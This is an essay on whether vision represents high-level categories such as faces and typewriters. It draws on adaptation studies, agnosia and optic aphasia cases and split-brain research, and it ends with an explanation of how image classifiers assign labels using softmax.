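Researchers can use brain imaging to study infants too young for most of these tasks. In a study published in 2026, Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues showed more than a hundred awake two-month-olds pictures from twelve categories, including cats, birds and trees. They scanned the infants using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in the brain's blood supply. Patterns of activity in the ventrotemporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects, already differed between the categories.

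Two-month-olds do not know the words for these things and have handled few of them, so neither language nor practice in using objects can explain the patterns. The patterns show that information about the categories has reached this part of the cortex. But pictures of cats also share curves, textures and proportions. A brain area that registered only these features would still respond more similarly to two cats than to a cat and a tree, so the pattern could be another stretched scale.

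The scans also don't show what the infant's brain does with the difference. The researchers themselves sorted the patterns into categories, using a computer and a list of which picture the infant was seeing. To show that the infant represents something as a cat, they would need evidence that some later process in her brain treats all cats alike, including unusual-looking ones, and treats things that merely look like cats differently.

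## Faces, pine trees and typewriters as things perception might represent

Adults, like the infants in the brain scans, may see only the shapes and textures that go with a category, not the category itself. Everyone in the debate accepts that vision represents low-level properties, such as colour, shape, texture, position and motion. Being a face, a pine tree or a typewriter is a high-level property, and philosophers disagree about which high-level properties vision represents by itself. The viewer would have to add the rest afterwards, by drawing on memory or judging what she is looking at.

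Faces and food mattered to our ancestors throughout their evolution, so natural selection could have given vision a category for each. An object is a typewriter because of what it is for, whatever it looks like. Typewriters have existed for only about two centuries, so if vision can represent them as typewriters, people must acquire that ability by learning.

### Teacups, pipe wrenches and pianos

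Burge expects experiments to show that vision has attributives for bodies, faces, certain facial expressions, causes and agents, as well as for food and danger, but he says the evidence is not yet secure, except perhaps for bodies. Block shares Burge's doubts about teacups. He says he can recognise a pipe wrench by sight without seeing it as a pipe wrench, and he thinks the same is true of baseball bats and CD cases.

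The philosopher Endre Begby called Burge's view "peculiarly reductive", since we can search a cluttered garage for a baseball bat and find it by looking. Block replies that we may be searching for a certain shape, colour and texture. He cites Rufin VanRullen, who argues from experiments that even people searching a scene for a face use low-level properties to find it.

Experts see some things differently from beginners. Burge explains that someone who knows about pianos attends to certain shapes and learns to group them, and these groups then prompt her to think of a particular type of piano. On his account, her vision has become better at processing shapes but has not acquired a category for pianos. Burge allows that concepts could in principle lead vision to produce a new high-level attributive, but says claims to have found such cases have a dismal record.

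### How pine trees look to someone who has learned to recognise them

The American philosopher Susanna Siegel (2006), in *Which Properties are Represented in Perception?*, argues that perception represents many more high-level properties than this. Suppose someone who cannot tell pine trees from other trees takes a job felling the pines in a mixed wood. After some weeks she can spot them at once, and they look different to her from the way they looked at first. Siegel's argument runs roughly as follows:

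1. Her overall experience of looking at a pine has changed.
2. If so, her visual experience has changed, and not just the thoughts and feelings that go with it.
3. If her visual experience has changed, then what it represents has changed.
4. If what it represents has changed, it now represents the tree as a pine.

Similarly, a page of Russian looks like a pattern of unfamiliar letters to someone who does not know the language, and looks quite different once she can read it.

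Few people would deny that something changes. But *Can We See Natural Kind Properties?* (2015) objects to the last step because the woodcutter may have learned to see a complex overall shape that pines share. Before her training she saw needles and branches, and now she sees them as forming a familiar whole. This would change both her experience and what it represents, but her experience would represent the tree only as pine-shaped, so it would be just as accurate if the tree were a good plastic imitation.

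Block supports this kind of explanation with experiments by Mary Peterson, who showed people pictures in which either the white or the black areas could be seen as the object and the rest as background. People were more likely to see the white area as the object when its outline was that of a standing woman than when the picture was upside down. So familiarity with an outline can change how vision divides up a scene. The effect occurred whether or not people knew what the shape was, which suggests that it did not depend on applying a category.

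One could also reject the second step and say that the woodcutter's judgements have become so quick that she mistakes them for part of what she sees. Burge and Block both think reflection on our own experience cannot settle this. Burge also doubts that perception could represent a natural kind such as *pine*, because having such a category requires being able to distinguish what a thing is from what it looks like, and he thinks perception cannot do this. The same reasoning seems to apply to typewriters, since someone with the category should be able to understand that a typewriter-shaped cake is not a typewriter.

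### Recognitional coextension

Siegel's argument is hard to test because we recognise things by their low-level properties. People shown a stream of unfamiliar pictures can recognise their contents moderately well at six pictures a second, and better than chance at twelve. Block says this leaves no time for knowledge to help much, so the shapes, colours and textures in each picture must be enough for recognition.

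So some cluster of low-level properties must be present whenever we can recognise a typewriter at a glance. It might include rows of small discs below a horizontal cylinder. Block calls such a cluster "recognitionally coextensive" with the category. The cluster and the category match only as far as our ability to recognise typewriters goes, so they need not apply to exactly the same objects. The cake has the cluster but is not a typewriter, and a crushed typewriter is still a typewriter but may lack the cluster.

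When someone sees the cake and says "typewriter", her vision may have represented the cluster, the category, or the cluster with the category left to judgement. All three explanations predict the same answer for the cake, as they would for any picture in a recognition test. To tell these explanations apart, a test must measure something other than which things people call typewriters.

In his later book, Block is less sure that there is always such a cluster for faces. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, responds to fearful faces through a route that bypasses the early visual cortex. It also connects directly to an area that specialises in faces, and nothing similar is known for typewriters.

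### Adaptation to faces and to the letter T

Block's preferred test uses adaptation. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. The mechanisms that respond to downward motion have become less sensitive, so those that respond to upward motion outweigh them. Similarly, someone who stares for a minute at a fearful face and then glances at a face ambiguous between fear and anger tends to see it as angry, whereas after staring at an angry face she tends to see it as fearful. When experimenters change the low-level properties of the faces but keep the expression, the effect weakens but does not disappear.

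Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010), in *Solving the upside-down puzzle*, tried to measure how much of such an aftereffect is specific to faces. They altered the height of the eyes in photographs. The eyes, nose and mouth form a rough T, and raising the eyes mainly lengthens its stem. If people adapt only to this simple shape, staring at an altered face should affect how they see a plain letter T as much as another face.

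People stared at a face or a T for 4 seconds, then judged whether another face or T was longer or shorter. Staring at a long one had an aftereffect: the next one looked shorter. With upside-down faces and Ts, the aftereffect was almost the same whether people went from face to face, from T to T or from one to the other, and only 8 per cent of it was specific to faces. With upright faces, 55 per cent was specific to faces and the rest carried over to the T.

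Block concludes that a representation specific to faces plays a slightly larger part than low-level shape in how we see upright faces. He admits that other low-level differences could be responsible, since turning a face upside down also reverses the curve of the eyebrows.

Other evidence is more mixed. *Visual adaptation and face perception*, a review of this research, reports that aftereffects can be equally strong for upright and inverted faces, but that adapting to one has little effect on the other. *Examining the Impact of Human Face Stimulus on Shape-Contrast Effects* reports that realistic faces produced stronger shape aftereffects than schematic faces or other objects, but that inverting the faces made no significant difference. That study used brief displays and did not repeat the experiment with the T, so it does not refute Susilo and colleagues, but it suggests that a complex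 shape can produce a strong aftereffect without the processing specific to upright faces.

### Burge's reply about shapes

Burge thinks Block is probably right that vision has attributives for faces, but he denies that adaptation alone can show it. Suppose vision represents only the curves of an angry mouth and brow, and the viewer applies the category *angry* afterwards in thought. Staring at an angry face makes her vision less sensitive to those curves. They then look less pronounced in the next face, so she is less inclined to think it is angry. Her use of the category has changed, although only her perception of shapes has adapted.

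He explains the 55 per cent in the same way. Faces have many shapes that a T lacks, so it is not surprising that adapting to these shapes affects other faces but not Ts. The remaining 45 per cent would come from the proportions that faces and Ts share.

This reply assumes that adaptation to simple features affects later stages of processing. It might not, because the later stages could correct for the change. May and Zhaoping (2019), in *Face perception inherits low-level binocular adaptation*, tested this by showing people patterns of random noise before faces. The patterns contained no faces, but they still affected how people perceived the faces that followed. Adaptation can therefore carry over to later stages in the way Burge needs, though this does not show that it fully explains any face aftereffect.

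Block answers that shape adaptation cannot explain every case. In a 2016 experiment by Anobile and colleagues, people tapped a finger quickly or slowly and then judged the number of flashes in a sequence or dots in a cloud. They judged the number lower after fast tapping and higher after slow tapping. The effect was about the same size for flashes as for dots, and it occurred almost entirely on the side where they had tapped. Taps, flashes and dots have no shape or texture in common, so the simplest explanation is that people adapted to number itself.

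This is good evidence that perception represents at least one high-level property, but faces do share shapes. So for faces, Block relies partly on aftereffects that persist despite large changes in the image, such as from a face seen from the front to one turned by 30 degrees. *Face Distortion Aftereffects Evoked by Featureless First-Order Stimulus Configurations* adds that they also persist across changes in size and position, and that aftereffects for a person's identity persist when the face is stretched vertically.

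Burge can accept these results because he thinks vision also groups specific shapes under generic ones. A generic face shape would cover every specific shape that leads a viewer to see a face, including the shapes of faces seen from different angles. He even says that such a grouping would make no sense without reference to faces, since faces and our reactions to them caused it to form.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about when the representation would be wrong. Gross notes that vision is at least somewhat accurate about a smiley face if it attributes only being face-shaped, but wrong if it attributes being a face. But the experiments measure how long or how angry a face looks, and these measurements would be the same on either view. Block suggests that what a visual state represents may depend on its effects outside vision. If the state automatically makes the viewer judge that someone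 is angry, we have reason to say it represents anger and not just a typical angry appearance. If Block is right, adaptation can help identify the state but cannot settle what it represents.

### A category in memory

Even if the viewer's state does represent the category, it may be neither a perception nor a belief. Burge distinguishes three levels of representation:

- Perceptual representations belong to a particular sense and depend on perceptual constancies.
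- Pre-conceptual cognitive representations go beyond perception but do not have the structure of propositions. Burge's examples are the mental maps that animals use to find their way, some representations of quantity and categories formed through learning in long-term memory.
- Conceptual representations have the structure of propositions and can serve as premises in inferences.

He compares the structure of representations at the lower two levels to the phrase "that F". A phrase of this form, such as "that typewriter", picks something out and characterises it without stating anything, whereas "That is a typewriter" makes a statement, which can be a premise or a conclusion. A property may have an attributive at every level, as shapes do, or only at the conceptual level, as economic recessions do.

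Suppose a cleaner has dusted around typewriters for years without learning what they are for. Her memory may contain a category that groups them together and becomes active whenever she sees one. She would then represent the machine as belonging to this category, although her vision might represent only its shape and she might have no beliefs about typewriters. Whether the category is *typewriter* or just *machine that looks like this* again depends on when applying it would be wrong. So even if vision has no attributive for typewriters, someone might still represent something as a typewriter without using a concept.

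The middle level also makes Block's task harder, because he has to distinguish perception from memory as well as from judgement. He cites an experiment by Caspar Schwiedrzik and Lucia Melloni, who showed people a tilted grid, asked which way it tilted, and then showed them an ambiguous one. The further the first grid tilted one way, the more often people saw the second as tilting the other way, whatever they had reported about the first. This effect, known as adaptation, therefore depended on the actual tilt and not on people's judgements. Burge replies that many cognitive processes, such as unconscious changes to a mental map, do not depend on judgement either. Tilt is also a low-level property.

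Burge thinks no single test can show that a category belongs to perception. He would combine adaptation with evidence about where in the brain the processing occurs, how fast it is, how people acquire the category and whether the effect depends on where the image falls on the retina. For instance, a category that people learn through explanations is more likely to be conceptual in origin. Most of us learn what typewriters are for partly this way.

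### Recognising a picture after 13 milliseconds

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking, by Ned Block* (2024), his review of Block's book, Mandelbaum bases his case for weak conceptualism largely on how fast people recognise things. The 13-millisecond displays he cites come from Molly Potter and her colleagues, who showed people 6 or 12 pictures in a row. At the fastest rate, all 12 took 156 milliseconds. Just before or after the series, people read a description such as "flowers" or "traffic jam" and had to say whether any picture matched it. They did better than chance even at the fastest rate.

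Mandelbaum thinks perception delivers "basic-level" concepts, which are neither very general nor very specific, such as *car* rather than *vehicle* or *jeep*. Things in a basic-level category tend to have similar shapes, and we usually identify a thing's basic-level category faster than its broader or narrower ones. *Typewriter* seems to be a basic-level concept, so on Mandelbaum's view perception may be able to deliver it even though typewriters are a recent invention.

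Block replies that processing of a picture can continue after the picture disappears. Each new picture interferes with the processing of the one before but need not stop it. He borrows a comparison with a car wash, in which one car can be drying while the next is being soaped. In Potter's experiment, a description appeared 200 milliseconds after the last picture, and people could take as long as they liked to answer, so they had time to see the pictures without concepts and apply concepts afterwards.

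The kind of image that follows each picture also matters. Maguire and Howe found that images made of lines and edges prevented recognition of pictures shown for 13 or 27 milliseconds, but not of those shown for 53. Block infers that the pictures were still at an early stage of visual processing when these images interfered with them. Mandelbaum points out that viewers still recognized pictures shown for 13 milliseconds with two of the four kinds of interfering image, and that 53 milliseconds is still very short. Both points are true, but even a very short display is compatible with Block's view if processing continues after the picture has gone.

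Mandelbaum's better evidence comes from experiments that time the whole response. People can move their eyes to a face within about 100 milliseconds, and they tend to do so even when they are supposed to look for a vehicle. He also cites a finding by Grill-Spector and Kanwisher that people know which basic-level category a picture belongs to as soon as they can tell that it shows anything at all. If applying the concept were a step after perception, he argues, it should take extra time.

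One possible answer is that people also have to make a judgement to report that there was something in the picture, so both responses may include a step after perception. Fast sorting may also depend on simple cues. Bria Long, Talia Konkle and their colleagues distorted pictures until people could no longer identify the objects in them. People still found a distorted animal faster among distorted artefacts than among other distorted animals, perhaps because animals have more curved outlines. But curvature would not be enough to distinguish a typewriter from a sewing machine.

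Mandelbaum also argues that a mechanism for detecting snakes would be useless if it represented only snake-like shapes, because the animal needs to know that there is a snake. The toad is a counterexample to the general form of this argument, because its prey detectors make it snap without, as far as we know, using any concept of prey. A visual state could likewise make a monkey jump back from a snake without being available for reasoning.

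Fast response times suggest that categorisation begins early, but they do not show that the categories are concepts. Nonconceptual visual categories would explain the same response times.

### An experiment with typewriters

Nobody seems to have tested typewriters by adaptation. A test would need typewriters that do not look alike. Early "index" typewriters, for example, had no keyboard. The user moved a pointer to a letter on a chart and worked a lever to print it.

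The experimenter makes a series of blended pictures, from an adding machine at 0 to an ordinary typewriter at 100, and finds the point, say 50, at which a person calls the blend a typewriter half the time. The person then stares at an index typewriter for 4 seconds and judges another blend. If staring at it makes typewriters harder to see, the blend will have to be more like a typewriter before she calls it one, so the halfway point will rise.

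A rise could come from shapes that index typewriters share with ordinary ones. Training could also teach people to group the two kinds of shape together, as Burge thinks happens with piano experts. To control for both possibilities, the experimenter trains two groups of people who have never heard of index typewriters. Both groups see the same pictures of machines equally often and learn to press one button for index and ordinary typewriters and another for everything else. One group is told that the machines that go with the first button are all typewriters. The other is told that these machines belonged to one collector, and that the ones with pointers are engraving tools. Both groups practise the same grouping of shapes, but only one learns that the grouping matches the category *typewriter*.

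| | Halfway point, "collector" group | Halfway point, "typewriter" group |
|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 50 | 50 |
| After adapting, if vision represents only shapes | 54 | 54 |
| After adapting, if vision also represents typewriters | 54 | 60 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern matters. Burge and Block should expect the same rise in both groups, since they think vision probably has no attributive for typewriters. Someone who extends Siegel's view of pine trees to typewriters should expect a larger rise in the group that knows what the index machines are. Mandelbaum should expect this too if the concept *typewriter* is active while vision is still processing the picture. If perception delivers the concept only at the end of that processing, adaptation might affect the shapes alone, and he could accept an equal rise.

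People in the "typewriter" group might just become more reluctant to say "typewriter" after staring at one. The experimenter can check this by showing the index machine on one side of the screen and then showing the blends on either side. Reluctance should affect both sides equally, while perceptual adaptation should be stronger on the side where the machine appeared. A difference between the sides would not rule out a category in visual memory, because some visual memories, as Burge points out, also depend on where the image fell on the retina.

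An equal rise in the two groups would count against a typewriter attributive but would not disprove it, since Block says nobody knows whether everything perception represents is subject to adaptation. A larger rise in the "typewriter" group, confined to one side, would be hard for Burge to explain by shape, because both groups had learned to group the same shapes. It would still leave open whether the category was a concept. Finding that out would require testing whether people could use it in reasoning.

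## Patients who recognise an object but cannot name it

The experiment with typewriters depends on people saying what they see. Some people lose this ability after a stroke, although they can still see, speak and explain what a typewriter is for. Neurologists distinguish two such disorders. Someone with *associative agnosia* can copy a drawing of a pipe but cannot say what it is or show how to use it. Someone with *optic aphasia* cannot name a pipe she sees, but she can often mime smoking it, and she can name it if she holds it or hears it described.

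Patients with either disorder still have the concept of a pipe, since they use it normally when they touch a pipe or hear about one. Frogs and babies, by contrast, may lack the relevant concepts. The damage in these patients affects either the route from sight to the concept or the route from the concept to the word. If it affects only the route to the word, a patient may represent the thing as a pipe, and even believe that it is one, without being able to say so.

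### Associative agnosia

In *Visual Agnosia*, a review of such disorders, Farah quotes a 1971 report by Rubens and Benson about a middle-aged man whose brain was damaged when his blood pressure suddenly fell. His language was normal. When shown a stethoscope, he described it as a cord with "a round thing at the end" and wondered whether it was a watch. He could not name a cigarette lighter until the examiner lit it. Yet he identified objects as soon as he touched them and made excellent copies of drawings he could not identify.

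When the patient could not name an object, he could not show how to use it either, and when he misnamed it, he mimed the use of the thing he had named. He could sort drawings into categories only if he could name what they showed. So there is no sign that he represented the stethoscope as a stethoscope, though he did represent it as long and as having a round part at one end.

When the examiner told the patient what an object was, he usually nodded and said "Yes, I see it now", and could then point out the stem and bowl of a pipe. But when the examiner asked him to suppose that it had not been a pipe, he was ready to believe that too. He never wavered like this about things he had touched. He seems to have taken the category from the examiner and then found parts that fitted it.

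The loss need not affect everything a patient sees. *Associative visual agnosia without alexia* (Albert, Reches and Silverberg, 1975) describes a man who could draw, describe and match objects without recognising them, but had no difficulty understanding written words.

### Optic aphasia

In 1973 Lhermitte and Beauvois described Jules F., who had had a stroke in the back left part of his brain. Veronelli (2024) describes AA, an 81-year-old housewife whose stroke damaged a similar area. Both patients were much worse at naming things by sight than in any other way.

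| Named correctly from | Jules F. | AA |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 95 of 130 (73%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Touch | 109 of 120 (91%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| A spoken definition | 120 of 125 (96%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| A characteristic sound | 24 of 25 (96%) | – |

Lhermitte and Beauvois also showed Jules F. 100 pictures of common objects. Whenever he mimed using an object, he did so correctly, even if he misnamed it. For example, he called a boot a hat while miming pulling on a boot. On another occasion he said that a picture of a tree showed a house with a straw roof. When the experimenters asked him to draw what he had seen, he drew a tree while insisting that he was drawing the roof.

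If any agreed sign can count as a report, then a mime that an examiner asks for is a report too, and Jules F. could still use his hands to report what he saw. His spoken reports were often false, and his drawing suggests that he did not notice the errors.

An examiner put a watch in front of another patient, a 70-year-old woman who had also had a stroke at the back of the left hemisphere. She called it "something with which to see", a pair of glasses. When the examiner asked what she would cut cloth with, she immediately answered "scissors", so she could find words. The examiner then asked her to mime using scissors, but she mimed winding a watch.

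Her winding gesture was wrong for scissors but fitted the watch. It cannot have come from what she had said, because neither "glasses" nor "scissors" would lead anyone to mime winding. It probably came from seeing the watch, in which case some part of her brain had identified it well enough to select an action that suits watches but not glasses. But this is one gesture by one patient, and a small knob on the side of almost anything might suggest winding.

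AA was less good at miming. She mimed the use of all 15 objects when she heard their names but only 7 of 15 when she saw them, so her stroke had also affected the route from sight to gesture. Her sorting of pictures is better evidence of recognition. She sorted 32 of them into animals, vegetables and tools without a mistake, though she might have done this partly by shape, since animals tend to have more curved outlines than tools. Her naming errors also suggest recognition. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she kept using the phrase for later objects, and she called an obsolete telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past". She seems to have known that the token was obsolete, which is hard to explain by its shape alone.

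### Rival explanations

To name an object she sees, a person has to see it, recognise it and find the word for it. An optic aphasic who can mime what she sees can apparently see it and recognise it, and if she can also name what she touches, she can find words. Farah points out that this leaves no step whose failure would explain the disorder.

Carl Freund, who introduced the term "optic aphasia" in 1889, explained the condition as a broken link between vision and speech. Damage to the left visual cortex leaves only the right hemisphere receiving visual information. Further damage to the splenium, the back part of the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, keeps this information from the language areas, which are usually on the left. On the simplest version of this account, the patient represents the watch as a watch and lacks only the word. Some theorists add a direct route from vision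 to names that bypasses meaning, and attribute optic aphasia to its loss. Farah objects that there is no independent evidence for such a route.

Coslett and Saffran proposed in 1989 that the right hemisphere recognises the object. Their patient, EM, could sort pictures into categories and match objects that go together, but called a trellis "vines". EM also understood written words but could not read them aloud. Farah finds the proposal explanatory because the patients' reading resembles that of the right hemisphere, which independent research has found to be much better with nouns than with grammatical or invented words.

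The right hemisphere also seems to draw coarser distinctions of meaning than the left. A patient who relied on it might represent a watch only as a small thing that people wear, which also describes a pair of glasses. If the woman who mimed winding a watch did so because she saw the watch, she must have represented it more specifically than this.

Another possibility is that optic aphasia is a mild agnosia, in which too little visual information reaches the patient's knowledge of objects. *Optic aphasia with pure alexia* (1998) describes a patient who had most trouble distinguishing objects with similar meanings. According to Farah, he always matched an envelope with a stamp when the other choices were a cube and some stairs. He did no better than chance when he had to match a palm tree with a pyramid instead of a fir tree. Someone with this kind of deficit might represent a watch as some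 sort of instrument without representing it as a watch.

Riddoch and Humphreys think that gestures make patients seem better at recognising objects than they are. A mime for a sock looks the same as one for a shoe, and an object's shape can suggest how to handle it. A person's hand can also respond to an object's shape without the person recognising the object. *Sensory Agnosias* (2011) describes a woman, DF, who could not tell visual shapes apart but opened her finger and thumb to the right width when she reached for a rectangular block.

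Farah replies that Jules F.'s wrong names usually called for quite different gestures from the ones he made, as when he called the boot a "hat". Shape also doesn't determine how we use an object, because a needle looks like a toothpick and a bowl looks like a helmet. DF's grip is a poor comparison too, because she was adjusting her hand to a block in front of her, not acting out its use. The best test would be to have patients mime only the uses of objects that look alike. If their gestures regularly distinguished needles from toothpicks, shape could hardly explain the difference.

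Difficult matching tests may also underestimate what patients recognise. Most people connect a palm tree with a pyramid by thinking of Egypt, and someone who cannot get from a picture to a word may be unable to make the connection this way. AA scored 35 out of 52 on one such test, below the normal range. But she had lost sight on her right side and tended to choose the picture on the left, so the score is a poor measure of how well she understood what she saw.

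The theory of mild agnosia also predicts that optic aphasia and visual agnosia differ only in degree. Larrabee, Levin and colleagues (1985), in *Visual agnosia contrasted with visual-verbal disconnection*, compared two patients who both had trouble naming objects and pictures. The patient with a disconnection between vision and speech could match colours to objects and understand mimes, but the agnosic patient could do neither. Farah adds that agnosics name real objects better than photographs and photographs better than drawings, whereas picture quality makes little difference to optic aphasics whose naming is about as poor. These contrasts are evidence against a difference only in degree, though some patients fall between the two disorders or move from one to the other.

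Sitton, Mozer and Farah suggested in 2000 that two small faults could together produce optic aphasia, one between sight and meaning and the other between meaning and words. Suppose each fault adds 6 units of noise to a signal and the brain can correct up to 10. When a patient mimes what she sees, the signal passes through only the first fault, and when she names what she touches, it passes through only the second. When she names what she sees, it passes through both and picks up 12 units, more than the brain can correct.

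A 1966 study by Bisiach supports this. His patients, who had general trouble finding words, named fewer pictures when the picture quality was poorer. Their ability to show by gesture or description that they recognised the pictures also dropped, but not enough to explain the drop in naming. Poor pictures seem to have acted like a mild fault in vision, added to the existing fault in naming. On this account, an optic aphasic usually represents the watch as a watch, but the signal is too noisy to produce the word.

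### Split-brain patients and unrecognised faces

Losing the connection between the hemispheres can also leave patients unable to name objects they feel with their left hand. *The Agnosias* (Bauer, 2006) describes patients who can show how to use an object in that hand but cannot name it unless they move it to the right hand. Each hand sends most of its information to the opposite hemisphere.

In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had cut the fibres between the hemispheres to control epilepsy. When they briefly showed a patient a picture of a spoon to the left of where she was looking, only her right hemisphere received it. She would typically say she had seen nothing, but when she felt among objects behind a screen with her left hand, she would pick out a spoon.

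She could have done this by matching shapes, without representing anything as a spoon. A later experiment by Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux is harder to explain this way. They showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's foot to his left, and asked him to choose related pictures. His left hand pointed to a shovel and his right to a chicken. A shovel does not look like snow, so his right hemisphere must have used knowledge about snow. When they asked him about the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not received the snow scene.

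People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, but some respond to familiar faces in ways they are unaware of. In 1984 Bauer showed a man with this disorder the faces of famous people and members of his family. For each face, Bauer read out five names and measured the man's skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. The response was largest to the correct name for about three faces in five, where chance would give one in five. When the man had to choose the name himself, he did no better than chance.

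Because Bauer measured responses to names, his result shows that the man's brain linked a particular face to a particular person. A larger response to familiar faces than to strange ones would have shown only that some faces seemed familiar. The link may have been only a learned association, like the pairings that the chimpanzee Lana could not extend to new items. The experiment does not show whether the man could have used it for anything else, such as remembering what that person did for a living.

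Patients with simultanagnosia, who usually report only one object at a time, provide similar evidence about ordinary categories. *Sensory Agnosias* describes two such patients who reported both objects more often when the objects were related, such as two tools. Their brains had apparently registered what the unreported objects were. But if the patients were partly guessing, seeing one tool might have led them to guess another.

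### Whether a denial is only caution

Someone who says she saw nothing may have had a faint experience that she was not confident enough to report. If so, she could have reported it but chose not to. Suppose a signal in her brain varies around 0 when a screen is blank and around 1 when it shows a faint picture, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If she is cautious and says she saw something only when the signal is above 2, she will deny seeing anything on 84 per cent of the trials with a picture. But if she has to say which of two screens had the picture and picks the one with the stronger signal, she will be right 76 per cent of the time. So a patient who denies seeing a picture but chooses correctly may just be cautious about reporting a weak signal.

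The usual reply is to make the patient choose in speech as well, since a patient who must answer cannot say "nothing" out of caution. Gazzaniga did this by showing a red or green light to the right hemisphere and asking the patient to name the colour. The patient's first guesses were no better than chance. The man in Bauer's experiment also had to choose one of five names, so caution does not explain why he failed. Either patient may still have had a very weak signal that a longer experiment would have detected in his choices.

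Caution explains optic aphasia even less well. A cautious person would say "I don't know", but Jules F. answered "hat". AA gave a wrong answer, never a refusal, for each of the 13 objects she failed to name by sight, and ten of these answers carried over something from an earlier one.

This reply concerns what patients can report and leaves open what they experience. The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient may have an experience of the spoon that the left cannot describe. *The methodological puzzle* argues that familiar criticisms of the evidence for experience without cognitive access apply equally to studies meant to show that experience requires such access. It adds that experiments that avoid asking for reports probably cannot settle the matter either. But a mental state can represent something as a spoon whether or not it is conscious, so the left hand's choice is evidence about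 representation even if we cannot tell what the patient experienced.

### Bayne's argument from agnosia

Bayne (2009), in *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content*, uses associative agnosia to argue that visual experience represents high-level properties such as being a tomato. His main example is the man who could not recognise the stethoscope. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The man's visual experience of a stethoscope differs from what it was before his illness.
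2. His experience still represents low-level properties as before, since he can copy drawings and match shapes.
3. So his experience has lost the representation of a category, that of being a stethoscope.

It follows that normal visual experience represents such categories. Siegel's woodcutter learns to recognise pines, while Bayne's patient loses the ability to recognise objects, but both arguments depend on the claim that the low-level properties in experience stay the same.

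There is good reason to doubt that agnosics otherwise perceive objects normally. Farah reports that they copy slowly, line by line, and that close study always reveals abnormal perception. When she asked one patient to name a picture of a baseball bat on four occasions, he said "paddle", "knife", "baster" and "thermometer", all objects of a similar shape. Another patient copied a carrot with a stray line across it and included the line, apparently without seeing that it did not belong. Two others could not tell drawings of possible solid objects from drawings of impossible ones, though the two kinds of drawing have similar parts. So these patients may have lost the ability to see how the parts of an object form a whole. Losing that ability would change what their experience represents, even if their experience had never represented categories.

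In *Perception of High-Level Content and the Argument from Associative Agnosia*, Hansen accepts that an agnosic's experience differs from a healthy person's. But she argues that the explanation that best fits the evidence is compatible with visual experience representing no high-level kinds.

The loss might also occur after perception. Someone who recognises a stethoscope normally has a feeling of familiarity and some expectations about what it does. If the man had lost only these, looking at a stethoscope would be different for him, but his *visual* experience could be the same as before. Bayne acknowledges that we have no direct access to the patient's experience. The man's words, "Yes, I see it now", do not settle the matter, because he might have said this if the parts had come together into a whole, if the thing had begun to look like a pipe, or if he had merely understood what it was.

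This objection assumes that perception ends before recognition begins. Farah suggests the brain may not work like this. A conventional computer could recognise a shape by comparing it with a stored copy. In a neural network, the strengths of the connections both transform the input and contain what the network has learned about objects, so there is no separate copy to compare it with. If the brain is similar, there may be no answer to whether the man lost perception of complex shapes or memory of them. He could still have separately lost his knowledge of what stethoscopes are for, but he showed that he had not when he touched one.

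### How much a missing name tells us

Suppose that AA recognises every object she sees. She names only 48 per cent of them, so she fails to name 52 per cent of the objects she recognises. If she did not recognise an object, she would almost certainly fail to name it. She is therefore only about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to fail when she does not recognise an object as when she does. For a healthy adult who can name 98 per cent of the objects they recognise, the figure is 50 (1/0.02).

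Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a person did or did not recognise an object. If a healthy adult then fails to name it, we should be about 98 per cent confident that they did not recognise it. If AA fails to name it, we should be only about 66 per cent confident. AA may recognise only 80 per cent of what she sees, in which case she names 60 per cent of the things she recognises. Failing to name an object would then be 2.5 times as likely when she does not recognise it as when she does, which is still a small ratio. Her failure to name a watch is therefore weak evidence that she does not represent it as a watch.

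It is harder to say whether patients like her also *believe* that it is a watch. A belief has to combine with the person's other beliefs, but a gesture might come from a state that affects only the hands. There is better evidence of belief in Jules F., who had no trouble dealing with the things he saw in everyday life. If he would have put the boot on his foot, it would be odd to say he believed it was a hat just because he called it one.

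The split-brain patient who chose the shovel is a more doubtful case, because the information his right hemisphere got from the picture of snow did not reach the reasoning he expressed in speech. An optic aphasic's hemispheres may still exchange some information about meaning. AA's stroke damaged the connection at the back of her brain, but Veronelli suggests that such information could still cross through a smaller connection near the front. AA combined what she saw with what she heard when she sorted pictures according to the spoken words for "animals", "vegetables" and "tools". A stricter test would be to put two objects on a table, tell an optic aphasic that, for example, the one that tells the time is broken, and ask her to hand over the one that works. If she regularly chose correctly, she would be drawing a conclusion from what the objects were, without having to name either.

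## Image classifiers with a class for typewriters

An optic aphasic may know what a typewriter is for and still be unable to name the one in front of her. An image classifier can correctly label a photograph of a typewriter, but nothing in it connects the label with paper, ribbons or noise. Many classifiers learned to do this from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into classes. A widely used version has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes (Piater, Stabinger and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*). One of the classes is "typewriter keyboard".

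### From a photograph to a name

The photograph enters the network as a long row of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The network itself consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant *b*, and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*).

A common choice for *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others alone. Units in the first layer take pixels as their inputs, and units in later layers take the outputs of earlier ones. Many early units respond to edges, and some later ones respond to things such as wheels or grass, as Timo Freiesleben (2023) reports in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. The last layer has one unit for each class, and the output of that unit is the score *z* for the class. A formula known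 as softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₖ)).

Suppose there are only three classes, and a photograph scores 5 for "typewriter keyboard", 3 for "computer keyboard" and 2 for "accordion". The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 175.9. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The program prints the name of the class with the highest probability.

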